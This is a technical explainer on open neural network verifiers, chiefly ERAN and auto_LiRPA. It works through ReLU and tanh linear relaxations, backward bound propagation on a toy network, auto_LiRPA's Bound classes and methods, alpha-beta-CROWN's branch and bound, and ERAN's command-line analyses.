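# Open neural network verifiers and their bounding modules: ERAN, auto_LiRPA and the activations they can handle

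## What a neural network verifier computes and what a bounding module does in it

A neural network computes its output in many small steps. Most are affine, meaning that they multiply the incoming numbers by fixed weights, add up the products and add a constant. Between the affine steps are nonlinear functions called activations. One of the simplest is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v). Running a network on one input shows very little about its output on nearby inputs, because two images that differ only in brightness, or in a single pixel, can get different labels.

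A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network's output satisfies a property for every input in a given region. ERAN, from ETH Zurich, and auto_LiRPA, a PyTorch library, are open source verifiers. Both replace each activation with simpler functions that bound it from below and above. A small separate piece of code, called a bounding module, supplies these functions. Which networks each tool can handle therefore depends largely on which bounding modules it has.

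### The verification problem

The standard example is image classification, where a network takes an image's pixel values, computes one score per class, and picks the class with the highest score. If each pixel of a correctly classified image can move up or down by at most ε, the region is a box with one interval per pixel. The property is that the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the box. A network with this property is robust on that region, and a test image counts as certified when a verifier has proved the property for it.

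Checking every image in the box is infeasible. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) did the count for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so even two allowed values per pixel make 2^784 images. An attack searches the box for a misclassified image, usually guided by gradients. Finding one disproves robustness, but a failed search doesn't prove that the network is robust. A verifier therefore has to bound the scores over the whole box at once.

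Singh and colleagues turn the property into arithmetic by subtracting each other class's score from the correct class's score. With r classes, the network is robust on the box exactly when all r − 1 differences are positive throughout it. The same form applies well beyond images. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a verifier built on auto_LiRPA, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write the problem as F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, where F may combine a controller, a model of the machine it steers and a condition for stability. In both settings, the verifier computes a lower bound on a function over a box and compares it with zero.

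A bound is *sound* if it holds for every input in the region, and a sound verifier never claims to have proved a false property. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, always proves or refutes the property. An incomplete one may return "unknown", which means that its bounds were too loose to decide whether the property holds and isn't evidence that the network violates it. In practice, a complete method can also finish with an inconclusive result, because users limit its running time. The α,β-CROWN pipeline that Li and colleagues describe starts with an attack, then runs one incomplete bounding pass, and only then splits the region into smaller boxes and bounds each of them (branch and bound). The time limit applies to this last stage.

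### From intervals to lines

Verifiers of this kind work on the network's computation graph, whose nodes are elementary operations, called operators. Li and colleagues use the toy function ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 as an example. Its graph has four operator nodes: multiply by 2, subtract 1, apply ReLU, and add 3.

*Interval bound propagation* takes the least computation of the ways to bound such a graph. It passes a lower and an upper bound forward through the nodes. If x lies in [0, 1], then 2x lies in [0, 2], 2x − 1 in [−1, 1], the ReLU output in [0, 1], and the result in [3, 4]. The bounds on a nonlinear node's input, here [−1, 1], are called its *pre-activation bounds* [l, u].

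On this toy function the intervals are exact. They lose accuracy when two nodes depend on the same input and a later node combines them, because an interval carries no information about which input produced which value. The method is attractive because it needs little computation. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020), which introduced auto_LiRPA, puts the amount at the same order as an ordinary run of the network, since the method computes two numbers per neuron instead of one.

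A *linear relaxation* keeps more. It is a pair of linear functions, one below the operation and one above it, valid over the pre-activation bounds. An affine operation is its own relaxation, with no error. For ReLU the tutorial by Li and colleagues gives three cases:

| Pre-activation bounds | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| l ≥ 0 | v | v |
| l < 0 < u | αv, for any α in [0, 1] | u(v − l)/(u − l) |

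If the interval [l, u] lies on one side of zero, ReLU is linear on it and the relaxation is exact, so all the error comes from intervals that straddle zero. For those intervals, the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and ReLU stays below it because ReLU is convex. The lower line is αv, which passes through the origin. It never exceeds ReLU, because αv is at most 0 when v is negative and at most v when v is positive. Singh and colleagues prove this as a lemma for every α between 0 and 1. Any α in that range is therefore sound, though some choices give tighter results.

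Singh and colleagues' method keeps only one lower line for each ReLU, although 0 and v are both valid lower bounds and together enclose ReLU more closely than either alone. They explain that if a neuron adds up p activations with positive weights and each has two lower lines, substitution produces 2^p lower bounds for that neuron, and the number grows rapidly over a few layers.

*Backward bound propagation*, sometimes called back-substitution, combines the relaxations. Singh and colleagues' DeepPoly and CROWN, which auto_LiRPA generalises, both use it. The method starts with the output and rewrites it step by step in terms of earlier nodes. Suppose the expression for a lower bound contains the term w·ReLU(v). If w is positive, the method replaces ReLU(v) with the lower line. If w is negative, it uses the upper line, because multiplying by a negative number turns an upper bound into a lower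 one. (For an upper bound on the output, it swaps the two lines.) It then writes v in terms of the previous layer, collects the coefficients, and repeats the process until only the network's inputs remain.

This leaves a linear function a·x + b. Its smallest value over a box is easy to find, because it occurs where each input with a positive coefficient is at the lower end of its interval and each input with a negative coefficient is at the upper end. If each pixel of an image x₀ can change by up to ε, this minimum is a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). Li and colleagues compare the amount of computation in the backward pass to that of computing a gradient.

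### A worked example

Take two inputs x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1], and compute

h1 = x1 + x2
h2 = x1 − x2
y = ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2)

How large can y get? The calculation below appears as one neuron in the running example of Singh and colleagues.

We first compute interval bounds. Both h1 and h2 lie in [−2, 2], so both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 2], and y lies in [0, 4]. No input gives y = 4, because that would require h1 = h2 = 2, and h1 equals 2 only at x1 = x2 = 1, while h2 equals 2 only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1.

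Now the backward method. The pre-activation bounds are l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the third row of the table applies. The upper line is 2(v + 2)/4, or 0.5v + 1. Both ReLU terms have coefficient +1 in y, and the bound in question is an upper one, so both get their upper lines:

y ≤ (0.5·h1 + 1) + (0.5·h2 + 1) = 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 + 2

Replacing h1 and h2 by their definitions gives

y ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 2 = x1 + 2

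The x2 terms cancel, which is the information the intervals had lost. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3.

The true maximum is 2. If h1 and h2 are both positive, y equals h1 + h2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one of them is positive, y equals that one, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, y is 0. The maximum is reached at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where h1 and h2 are both 1. The remaining error comes from the gap between each ReLU's output, which is 1 at this point, and its upper line, which is at 1.5.

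Intervals fail to prove the property y < 3.5, but the backward pass succeeds. The property y < 2.75 is also true, but the backward pass gives an upper bound of 3, so an incomplete verifier returns "unknown". Branch and bound cuts the square of inputs into four quarters and repeats the calculation on each. On the quarter where x1 and x2 both lie in [0, 1], h1 can no longer be negative, so its relaxation is exact, while h2 lies in [−1, 1] and has the upper line 0.5v + 0.5. The upper bound on y is therefore 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, which is at most 2.5. By symmetry, the quarter below also gives 2.5, and the two quarters on the left give 1, so y < 2.75 on the whole square.

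The rest of Singh and colleagues' network shows why a verifier should bound the difference between two scores rather than each score separately. They add a second neuron, z = ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2), and two output scores, s1 = ReLU(y) + ReLU(z) + 1 and s2 = ReLU(z). Backward propagation bounds s1 to [1, 5.5] and s2 to [0, 2]. These ranges overlap and allow s1 − s2 to be as low as −1. If the verifier adds the difference to the graph as its own node, ReLU(z) cancels, leaving s1 − s2 = ReLU(y) + 1, with bounds [1, 4]. This proves that the first score is always larger.

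In this example the pre-activation bounds came directly from the inputs. Deeper in a network, the verifier has to compute them before relaxing the activations. It can treat each hidden neuron as the output and run the backward pass from there, or it can use a faster method such as interval propagation. Xu and colleagues favour the faster approach for training, where the computation has to be repeated many times. However, loose pre-activation bounds substantially loosen the output bound. If the only bounds available for h1 and h2 had been [−4, 4], the upper lines would have been 0.5v + 2 and the bound on y would have been 5.

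### The contract of a bounding module

Nothing in the backward pass used the definition of ReLU after the two lines were in hand. The code that traverses the graph multiplies, adds and swaps lines according to sign. So a verifier can keep all its knowledge of a particular activation in one place, the *bounding module*, with a short contract. Pre-activation bounds l and u go in. Out come four numbers, a slope and a constant for each of two lines, such that

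c·v + d ≤ σ(v) ≤ c′·v + d′ for every v in [l, u]

where σ is the activation. For interval propagation the module returns two numbers that enclose σ over [l, u]. The rest of the verifier needs to know nothing else about the activation. (auto_LiRPA packages each module as a Python class.)

Paulsen and Wang (2022) describe both ERAN and auto_LiRPA this way in *LinSyn*. The tools call a module at run time whenever they need a linear bound for an activation, and LinSyn, a program that derives such bounds automatically, can replace that module. The paper prints the inequality for the ReLU relaxation with its two sides swapped; the table above gives the correct order.

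Xu and colleagues call a bounding module an oracle function and define one for each type of operation. By their soundness theorem, if every oracle function returns valid bounds for its own node, then the linear functions left at the end of the backward pass are valid bounds for the output, whatever the shape of the graph. But if a module's upper line falls below the activation anywhere in [l, u], every proof that relies on that module is suspect, and the code that traverses the graph cannot detect the error.

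Replacing ReLU with tanh in the worked example changes little besides the bounding lines. For an interval [l, u] that straddles zero, Singh and colleagues bound tanh by two parallel lines whose slope is the smaller of tanh's derivatives at l and u. The lower line meets the curve at l, and the upper line meets it at u. Tanh's slope inside the interval is never smaller than that of the lines, so the curve rises at least as fast as they do and stays between them. Over [−2, 2] the slope is about 0.071 and the upper line is about 0.071v + 0.823. The same substitution as before gives y ≤ 0.141·x1 + 1.645, so y is at most about 1.79. Interval bounds would give 1.93, and the true maximum is 1.52.

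The module handles operators with two inputs in the same way, but it takes an interval for each input and returns planes instead of lines. For a product x·y, (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative when x and y are at least their lower bounds l_x and l_y. Expanding this product gives one valid lower plane, xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y. Li and colleagues list this plane with one more lower plane and two upper ones. They conclude that the backward algorithm can handle any nonlinear node that has a linear relaxation which takes little computation. The same module also works when the verifier splits the input region, because the verifier only has to call it again for each smaller box with narrower pre-activation bounds.

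DeepPoly also requires each module to return an interval along with its lines, and the interval must contain every value the lines allow. For ReLU over [−2, 2] with α = 1, the lower line reaches −2, so the module must report −2 as its lower bound, although ReLU never goes below 0. Singh and colleagues impose this rule to keep the later steps efficient. It is easy to break by mistake because 0 looks like the better bound.

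### Why tightness at one neuron is only a stand-in

The contract requires the lines to be sound but not close to the activation, so a module could comply with lines so loose that the verifier would prove almost nothing. Users want the tightest possible bound at the output. Paulsen and Wang point out that this measure involves every neuron in the network, which makes it impractical to compute while bounding a single one. The usual practice is to use a local measure instead, making the area under the upper line as small as possible and the area under the lower line as large as possible. Paulsen and Wang report that this heuristic works well, and that minimising the gap between line and activation instead gave them almost identical results.

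In the worked example, local measures fail to distinguish between slopes that give different lower bounds on y. Over [−2, 2], the area under the lower line αv, counted as negative below the axis, is zero for every α. DeepPoly's rule is to use α = 0 or α = 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the upper and lower lines, but here both areas are 4. Setting α = 0 for both neurons gives y ≥ 0, which is exact, while α = 1 gives y ≥ h1 + h2 = 2·x1, which can be as low as −2.

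The best α for these two neurons depends on the output. α = 0 works for y, but if the output becomes y − 2·x1 and everything before it stays the same, α = 0 gives the bound −2·x1, which can be as low as −2, while α = 1 gives 2·x1 − 2·x1 = 0, which is again exact. The pre-activation bounds are the same in both cases, so a module that receives only l and u has to return the same lines for both, and one of the outputs will get a looser bound than necessary. A verifier can recover some of this loss by leaving α open and adjusting it afterwards to tighten the output bound, but this takes extra computation.

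### ERAN and auto_LiRPA

ERAN, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks, comes from the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich and includes DeepPoly and several related analyses, some of which are complete. The lab's description lists ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling as supported activations. For each test image, ERAN prints "Verified safe" if it finds a proof, "Verified unsafe" if it finds a concrete counterexample, and "Failed" if it finds neither.

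auto_LiRPA takes its name from linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, the name that Xu and colleagues give to this family of methods. According to the documentation of auto_LiRPA, users write only the ordinary forward computation of their model in PyTorch, and the library traverses the graph and derives bounds for any node, by interval propagation, by the backward method or by combinations of the two. It is also the core library of α,β-CROWN, which the project's README, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA*, names as the winner of the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers.

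## Running auto_LiRPA: from a PyTorch model to a proved bound

auto_LiRPA runs inside an ordinary PyTorch script. It needs Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.0 or newer. The README that Ecosyste.ms copies has users clone the repository and run `pip install .`. The script below follows the pattern of auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start* and bounds the network from the worked example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs in [−1, 1].

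```python
import numpy as np
import torch
from torch import nn
from auto_LiRPA import BoundedModule, BoundedTensor, PerturbationLpNorm

class Toy(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.w1 = nn.Linear(2, 2, bias=False)
        self.w2 = nn.Linear(2, 1, bias=False)
        self.w1.weight.data = torch.tensor([[1., 1.], [1., -1.]])
        self.w2.weight.data = torch.tensor([[1., 1.]])

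    def forward(self, x):
        return self.w2(torch.relu(self.w1(x)))

x0 = torch.zeros(1, 2)                           # centre of the square
model = BoundedModule(Toy(), x0)                 # build the graph
box = PerturbationLpNorm(norm=np.inf, eps=1.0)   # each input moves by up to 1
x = BoundedTensor(x0, box)
lb, ub = model.compute_bounds(x=(x,), method="backward")
```

`ub` should be 3, as in the hand calculation, and `lb` should be 0. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* page lists five rules for choosing the slope of the lower ReLU line. The default, `adaptive`, sets it to 0 or 1 for each neuron whose interval [l, u] straddles zero. Xu and colleagues give the condition for choosing 1 as u > |l|, which means the upper line's slope is above one half. *Bound Options* says the upper slope must be greater than one, which can't be right because that slope is u/(u − l), and this is always below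 one when l is negative. In the toy network, u and |l| are both 2, so the lower slope is 0. The option `one-lb` always uses slope 1 and would give the looser lower bound of −2.

### From the model to a graph of operators

The constructor of `BoundedModule` takes the model and a dummy input. Only the dummy's shape matters, and it must match the real input's shape in every dimension except the batch size. The constructor converts the model into a graph in the style of ONNX, an exchange format that stores a network as a list of elementary operations with standard names. For each operation, it then creates an object from the library's Python class for that operation's name. In a user's error report on version 0.1, which Lightrun reproduces, the constructor calls a conversion routine, which calls code in `parse_graph.py`. The internal names may have changed since that old version.

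Once the graph exists, auto_LiRPA no longer uses the class `Toy` to compute bounds, so two models written in different styles get the same bounds if they produce the same operations. An activation written as a single Python function can become several nodes in the graph.

The developer of bound_propagation, a competing library, objects to this design, arguing in its README that working on generic ONNX nodes breaks two standard principles of software design. The objection concerns how the code is organised and doesn't affect soundness. bound_propagation instead takes a network built as a tree of PyTorch modules and pairs each module with a bounding counterpart. The graph has a practical advantage for users because it includes arithmetic written directly in the `forward` function. Li and colleagues rely on this when they bound a system whose next state is x + 0.1·N(x), where N is a small network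 and the addition is plain PyTorch code.

Xu and colleagues divide the nodes into independent ones, which hold the inputs and weights, and dependent ones, which compute values from other nodes. Weights are normally constant, but because they are nodes, as the inputs are, a user can also give them a range and bound how far the output can move when they change.

### Attaching the region

`PerturbationLpNorm` describes the region, and `BoundedTensor` attaches it to a concrete input. The result still works as an ordinary tensor, so `model(x)` returns the usual prediction. With `norm=np.inf`, the region is a box. Other values of p give other balls around x₀, and separate classes handle changes to a limited number of entries and the replacement of words with synonyms.

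The region enters the calculation mainly at the end of a pass, when the library has a linear function a·x + b and needs its extreme values. Each perturbation class has a method for this, called `concretize`. For a ball of radius ε in the p-norm, Xu and colleagues give

lower bound = a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖_q, upper bound = a·x₀ + b + ε‖a‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For a box, q is 1, which gives the sum of absolute coefficients used earlier. For a disk of radius 1 around the origin, q is 2, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 range over [−√2, √2] instead of [−2, 2]. The upper ReLU lines become 0.5v + 0.71, and substituting them gives y ≤ x1 + 1.41, so y is at most 2.41. The ReLU module is the same in both cases but receives a narrower interval for the disk.

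The synonym class handles a region that is far from a ball: up to δ words of a sentence may change, each to a word from its own list. Xu and colleagues find the minimum by dynamic programming. They go through the sentence word by word, keeping the lowest sum for each number of replacements made so far. At each word they either keep the original or replace it with the synonym that lowers the sum most.

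### What a Bound class provides

Each node is implemented by a subclass of `Bound`, which is auto_LiRPA's version of the bounding module. The library's *API Usage* describes four methods for these subclasses.

| Method | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| `forward` | ordinary values | the operator's ordinary output |
| `interval_propagate` | a lower and an upper bound for each input | a lower and an upper bound for the output |
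| `bound_forward` | linear functions of the network's input that enclose each of the operator's inputs | linear functions of the network's input that enclose its output |
| `bound_backward` | the coefficients that the bound under construction puts on this operator | coefficients for the operator's inputs, and constants |

The base class has a default `interval_propagate` for monotone operators, which a subclass switches on with `use_default_ibp = True`. This default would give wrong bounds for a non-monotone operator such as sine, which is 0 at both ends of [0, π] but reaches 1 in between.

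`bound_backward` does a little more than the contract described earlier, in which the module returns a slope and a constant for each of two lines and the surrounding code picks between them. In auto_LiRPA the operator's own class picks. It receives two sets of coefficients, `last_lA` for the lower bound and `last_uA` for the upper one, and reads the pre-activation bounds from the `lower` and `upper` attributes of its input nodes. If the lower and upper lines have slopes s and s′ and constants c and c′, the formulas in Xu and colleagues' list amount to this for the lower bound:

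new coefficient = A⁺·s + A⁻·s′
added constant = A⁺·c + A⁻·c′

where A⁺ keeps the positive entries of the incoming coefficients and A⁻ the negative ones. For the upper bound the two lines trade places. In the toy network the ReLU node receives (1, 1) for both bounds. For the lower bound it returns coefficients (0, 0) and constant 0, and for the upper bound (0.5, 0.5) and constant 2. Someone who writes a new class therefore has to get the signs right as well as the lines. (The `custom_ops` argument of `BoundedModule` registers such a class under an operator name.)

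`bound_forward` is used in *forward mode*, a third way of propagating bounds besides intervals and the backward method. Like the backward method, forward mode propagates linear functions, but it works from the input towards the output. It gives each node a lower and an upper linear function of the network's input, built from those of the node's predecessors. On the toy network, forward mode also gives y ≤ x1 + 2, but it gives looser bounds than the backward method once two branches of the graph share a node.

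### The backward pass on a general graph

The two-score network from the earlier example has this kind of sharing, because s1 = ReLU(y) + ReLU(z) + 1 and s2 = ReLU(z) both use ReLU(z), where z = ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2). The output node is d = s1 − s2.

Xu and colleagues' algorithm gives every node a coefficient, which starts at 1 for the output and 0 everywhere else, and keeps one running constant, which starts at 0. It also counts, for each node, how many nodes that lead to the output take it as input and still await processing. These are its pending consumers. Then it works through a queue that at first holds only the output:

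1. Take the next node from the queue and call its `bound_backward` with its coefficient.
2. Add the returned coefficients to those of its input nodes, and the returned constant to the running constant.
3. Lower the count of each input node by one, and put the node in the queue if its count has reached zero and it isn't a network input or a weight.
4. Set the processed node's own coefficient back to 0.

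When the queue is empty, only the inputs still have coefficients. The run below computes the lower bound on d, using a lower slope of 0 wherever the interval straddles zero.

| Node | Coefficient | Effect of processing it |
|---|---|---|
| d | 1 | s1 gets 1, s2 gets −1 |
| s1 | 1 | ReLU(y) gets 1, ReLU(z) gets 1, constant becomes 1 |
| s2 | −1 | ReLU(z) gets −1, so its total is 0 |
| ReLU(y) | 1 | y gets 1 (y is never negative, so ReLU is exact) |
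| ReLU(z) | 0 | nothing |
| y | 1 | ReLU(h1) and ReLU(h2) get 1 each |
| z | 0 | nothing |
| ReLU(h1), ReLU(h2) | 1, 1 | lower lines with slope 0, so h1 and h2 get 0 |
| h1, h2 | 0, 0 | nothing |

What remains is 0·x1 + 0·x2 + 1, so d ≥ 1, the same lower bound as before.

The count in step 3 stops the algorithm from processing ReLU(z) right after s1, when it has coefficient 1 but still one pending consumer. If the algorithm processed it then and again after s2, it would replace +ReLU(z) by its lower line, 0, and −ReLU(z) by minus its upper line, −(0.5z + 1). The two would no longer cancel, and the remaining expression would be y − 0.5z = 0.5·ReLU(h1) + 1.5·ReLU(h2), with a lower bound of 0. That bound is sound, but it doesn't prove that d is positive. Forward mode gives an even looser lower bound on this graph, −1, because it fixes a lower function for s1 and an upper function for s2 before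 it reaches the subtraction.

In the library, a node is usually a whole layer, so its coefficient is a matrix with one row per output and one column per neuron. ReLU(h1) and ReLU(h2) are then a single node, and one call to the module handles both. `compute_bounds` accepts a matrix `C` that acts as one more linear layer after the output, so the user doesn't have to add d to the model. For two scores, the row (1, −1) gives their difference. With ten classes, `C` has nine such rows. To get the linear function itself as well as its extreme values, a user can set `return_A=True` and name the nodes in `needed_A_dict`.

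### Where the pre-activation bounds come from

The table assumes that y is at least zero and that z, h1 and h2 can each be negative or positive. The library first has to compute the range of each. According to Li and colleagues, the simplest method, which also gives the tightest bounds, is to run a separate backward pass from each node whose bounds a module needs. Such a pass may need bounds for earlier nodes, and the recursion ends at the inputs, whose ranges are known.

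In the two-score network, the passes from h1 and h2 come first. They go through no activation and give [−2, 2] for both. The passes from y and z come next. They go through the first ReLU layer and give [0, 3] for y and [−2, 2] for z. The final pass, from d, goes through both ReLU layers. In total, the library calls ReLU modules three times, twice for the first layer and once for the second. In a chain of L activation layers, the pass for layer k goes through the k − 1 layers before it and the final pass goes through all L, so the library makes L(L + 1)/2 calls, or 55 for ten layers. All the calls for one layer use the same interval [l, u], so with a fixed rule for the slopes the module gives the same pair of lines each time, though the incoming coefficients differ.

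The passes for hidden layers also start from a larger matrix than the final pass, with one row for every neuron in the layer. Users can choose between this full recursion and faster alternatives with the `method` argument. The last column gives bounds on d calculated by hand from the rules, with s1, s2 and d as separate nodes and lower slopes of 0. The true range of d is [1, 3].

| `method` | Hidden nodes | Output | Bounds on d |
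|---|---|---|---|
| `IBP` | `interval_propagate` | `interval_propagate` | [−1, 7] |
| `Forward` | `bound_forward` | `bound_forward` | [−1, 6] |
| `CROWN-IBP` | `interval_propagate` | `bound_backward` | [1, 4] |
| `Forward+Backward` | `bound_forward` | `bound_backward` | [1, 4] |
| `CROWN` | `bound_backward` | `bound_backward` | [1, 4] |

(`backward`, the name in the script, is the same as `CROWN`. There is also `CROWN-Optimized`, or `alpha-CROWN`, which repeats the backward pass while it adjusts the free slopes.)

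CROWN-IBP's bound is as tight as CROWN's in this example. Interval arithmetic gives y the range [0, 4] instead of [0, 3], but ReLU is exact on both. The bounds differ if we change the network's output to ReLU(y − 3.5). CROWN proves that y is at most 3, so the argument is always negative and the output is exactly 0. With the interval bounds, the argument can reach 0.5, so the ReLU needs a sloping upper line and CROWN-IBP can only prove that the output is at most 0.375.

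On real networks the differences can be much larger. Xu and colleagues tested a normally trained Transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences with 82.0% accuracy. When one word could change to a synonym, intervals certified 0.6% of the test sentences, forward mode 60.6%, and the forward and backward mixture 65.0%. With up to six changed words, forward mode fell to 35.0% and the mixture to 38.7%. For an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, none of the three certified more than 0.6%. These are small models from 2020, but the results are a reason to try more than one mode before giving up on a network. The script `simple_verification.py`, described on auto_LiRPA's examples page, runs intervals, CROWN-IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN on the same small image classifier and is probably the best first thing to run after installation.

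A user who already has good intervals can pass them in. With `interm_bounds`, the library uses the given bounds for the named layers instead of computing its own. With `reference_bounds`, it still computes its own and keeps the tighter of the two. In both cases the proof is valid only if the supplied bounds are correct, because a module's lines are valid only for the interval it receives. Setting the environment variable `AUTOLIRPA_DEBUG=1` shows the layer names that both arguments need.

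### What the 2020 paper added

Most of the relaxations were not new. Xu and colleagues say that earlier work had covered the common operations, and they leave the formulas to an appendix. But before 2020, each new architecture needed its own derivation and its own program. Wong and colleagues had done this for convolutional residual networks, Zügner and Günnemann for graph networks, Ko and colleagues for recurrent networks, and Shi and colleagues for Transformers. Xu and colleagues compare this to the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers worked out every network's gradients by hand. With the queue and the counts, one program covers any graph without cycles, provided that every operator in it has a class. On a plain feedforward network the method is still CROWN, so it extends CROWN to more architectures without tightening its bounds.

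The bounds are also differentiable, so a training loop can use them in its loss. The usual approach needs one row of `C` per class, which takes a lot of time and memory when there are many classes. Xu and colleagues' method, loss fusion, makes the loss itself the output node, so `C` needs only one row. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, one epoch for a seven-layer convolutional network took 12 seconds with normal training, 56 with backward bounds and 33 with loss fusion. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all four of their test networks ran out of memory at the same batch size without loss fusion. Accuracy improved less. With pixel changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their best verified error, the share of test images that aren't certified, was 66.62%, against 66.94% for the best earlier result of this type.

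According to the README's list of changes, the library has since gained slope optimisation for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling, and support for splitting on individual ReLU neurons, both in July 2021. Splitting on general nonlinearities followed in September 2023, along with optimisable bounds for sine, cosine and GELU, an activation common in Transformers. In December 2025, the library extended its bounds on derivatives to networks with tanh and sigmoid. All of these features still work through the four methods of a `Bound` class.

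### Inside α,β-CROWN

`compute_bounds` returns numbers and stops there, even when they leave a property such as y < 2.75 undecided. α,β-CROWN puts the library inside a larger search. The interface in Li and colleagues' tutorial takes the same PyTorch model, and the toy problem looks like this:

```python
from abcrown import (ABCrownSolver, ConfigBuilder, IOConstraints,
                     input_vars, output_vars)

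x, y = input_vars(2), output_vars(1)
cfg = ConfigBuilder.from_defaults().set("bab/timeout", 30)
solver = ABCrownSolver(Toy(), x, y, config=cfg)
problem = IOConstraints(
    input_vars=x, output_vars=y,
    input_constraints=(x >= [-1.0, -1.0]) & (x <= [1.0, 1.0]),
    output_constraints=(y[0] < 2.75))
print(solver.verify(constraints=problem).status)
```

The status is `verified`, `falsified` or `unknown`. The search for a counterexample usually comes first. It uses projected gradient descent, which starts from a large batch of points in the box, moves each one in the direction that reduces the margin by which the property holds, and moves any point that leaves the box back inside. If the property were y < 1.9, a point near x1 = 1, x2 = 0 would violate it, and the run could end as `falsified` without calling a bounding module. For y < 2.75 no counterexample exists, so the search finds nothing.

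Next, auto_LiRPA runs one pass of bound propagation. If the bounds prove the property, the run ends as `verified`. On the toy problem, plain CROWN gives y ≤ 3, which doesn't prove the property. The last stage then uses the pre-activation bounds from this pass as a starting point.

That stage is branch and bound. Li and colleagues describe it with a stack that starts with one box covering the whole region. The program takes a batch of boxes from the stack and bounds them all at once on the GPU. It discards the boxes on which the bounds prove the property, splits each of the others in two and puts the halves back on the stack. If the stack becomes empty, the property holds everywhere. In the toy problem, one split is enough. On the half where x1 lies in [0, 1], both h1 and h2 lie in [−1, 2], the upper lines are (2/3)v + 2/3, and the substitution gives y ≤ (4/3)·x1 + 4/3, which is at most 2.67.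 On the other half, the same steps give an upper bound of 1.33.

Every box needs its own bounds, so most of the module calls in a hard problem happen at this stage. Li and colleagues report that a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The program also keeps looking for counterexamples inside the smaller boxes, where they may be easier to find. The script above limits this stage to 30 seconds.

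Cutting the input region works well for two inputs but badly for an image with thousands of pixels. α,β-CROWN can instead cut on a neuron, separating the case where a particular ReLU's input is negative from the case where it isn't, so that this ReLU is exact in both. The β in the name refers to how bound propagation accounts for this extra condition, and the α refers to the adjustable slopes. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) reports that this method reduced verification time by up to three orders of magnitude on a common CIFAR-10 benchmark, compared with earlier branch and bound that solved a linear program for each case. A run stopped early still yields a sound lower bound from the cases explored so far, often tighter than the bound from a single pass.

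## Running ERAN: choosing an analysis and finding where its activations are bounded

auto_LiRPA keeps its bounding modules in Python, next to the code that traverses the graph. ERAN splits the work between two repositories. A Python program reads the network and organises the run, and a compiled library called ELINA does the numerical work, including the bounds on activations. ERAN also offers several analyses, and they need different things from an activation's bounding rule, so a rule written for one of them doesn't automatically serve the others.

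### A run from the command line

Installing ERAN takes more work than installing auto_LiRPA. The instructions in ETH Zurich's *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks*, the project's README, have users compile three mathematical libraries, install Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver with free academic licences, and then compile ELINA with Gurobi support. A script, `install.sh`, automates most of this. After that, ERAN runs as a command-line program and the user writes no Python:

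```
cd tf_verify
python3 . --netname ../nets/onnx/mnist/convBig__DiffAI.onnx \
          --epsilon 0.1 --domain deepzono --dataset mnist
```

This command tests a convolutional network on 100 MNIST images. ERAN first runs the network normally on each image and prints an error message if the label is wrong. For each correctly classified image, it tries to prove robustness to pixel changes of up to 0.1, and at the end it prints the share of these images that it certified.

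The networks in the README's examples are all ONNX files, and the downloadable ones were trained in PyTorch or TensorFlow. Users have to specify how the training code scaled the pixels, with `--mean` and `--std`. The default mean is 0 for MNIST and 0.5 per channel otherwise, and the default standard deviation is 1. If training used other values and the user keeps the defaults, a "Verified safe" result applies to wrongly scaled images.

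ERAN can also analyse regions other than a box around one image, such as a range of rotations. It encloses the rotated images in boxes before the network analysis starts. Singh and colleagues proved in 2019 that a small network recognises one handwritten 3 at every angle between −45 and 65 degrees, even if each pixel value first changes by up to 0.001. A single box around all the rotated images was too large for the proof, so they cut the range into 220 pieces of half a degree and ran the analysis on a box for each. To compute each box accurately, they cut its piece into 300 smaller ones. The proof took about eight minutes.

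### From the network file to ELINA

For the analysis, Singh and colleagues represent a network as a list of assignments, one per neuron, in which each variable depends only on earlier ones. The network from the worked example becomes

h1 ← x1 + x2
h2 ← x1 − x2
r1 ← max(0, h1)
r2 ← max(0, h2)
y ← r1 + r2

The ERAN papers describe a network as a list of assignments of four kinds: affine, ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, and max-pooling. Convolutions count as affine. The analysis goes through the list and applies a rule to each assignment to bound the variable it defines. These rules, which the papers call abstract transformers, are ERAN's bounding modules.

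The rules for activations are in ELINA. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) introduced the DeepZ analysis in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. They wrote the verifier in Python and the rules in C for speed, and published the C code as part of ELINA. According to ETH Zurich's README for ELINA, *ETH Library for Numerical Analysis*, the library was made for analysing ordinary programs but also contains DeepZ and DeepPoly, with CPU and GPU versions of DeepPoly. In the build instructions, DeepPoly and GPU support have separate configuration switches, and the GPU code, in the `gpupoly` folder, has its own build step.

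The `--domain` option selects the analysis:

| `--domain` | Analysis | What it needs for an activation |
|---|---|---|
| `deepzono` | DeepZ | two parallel lines |
| `deeppoly` | DeepPoly | a lower line, an upper line and an interval |
| `gpupoly` | GPUPoly | the same as DeepPoly, in GPU code |
| `refinezono` | RefineZono | DeepZ's lines, and constraints for a solver |
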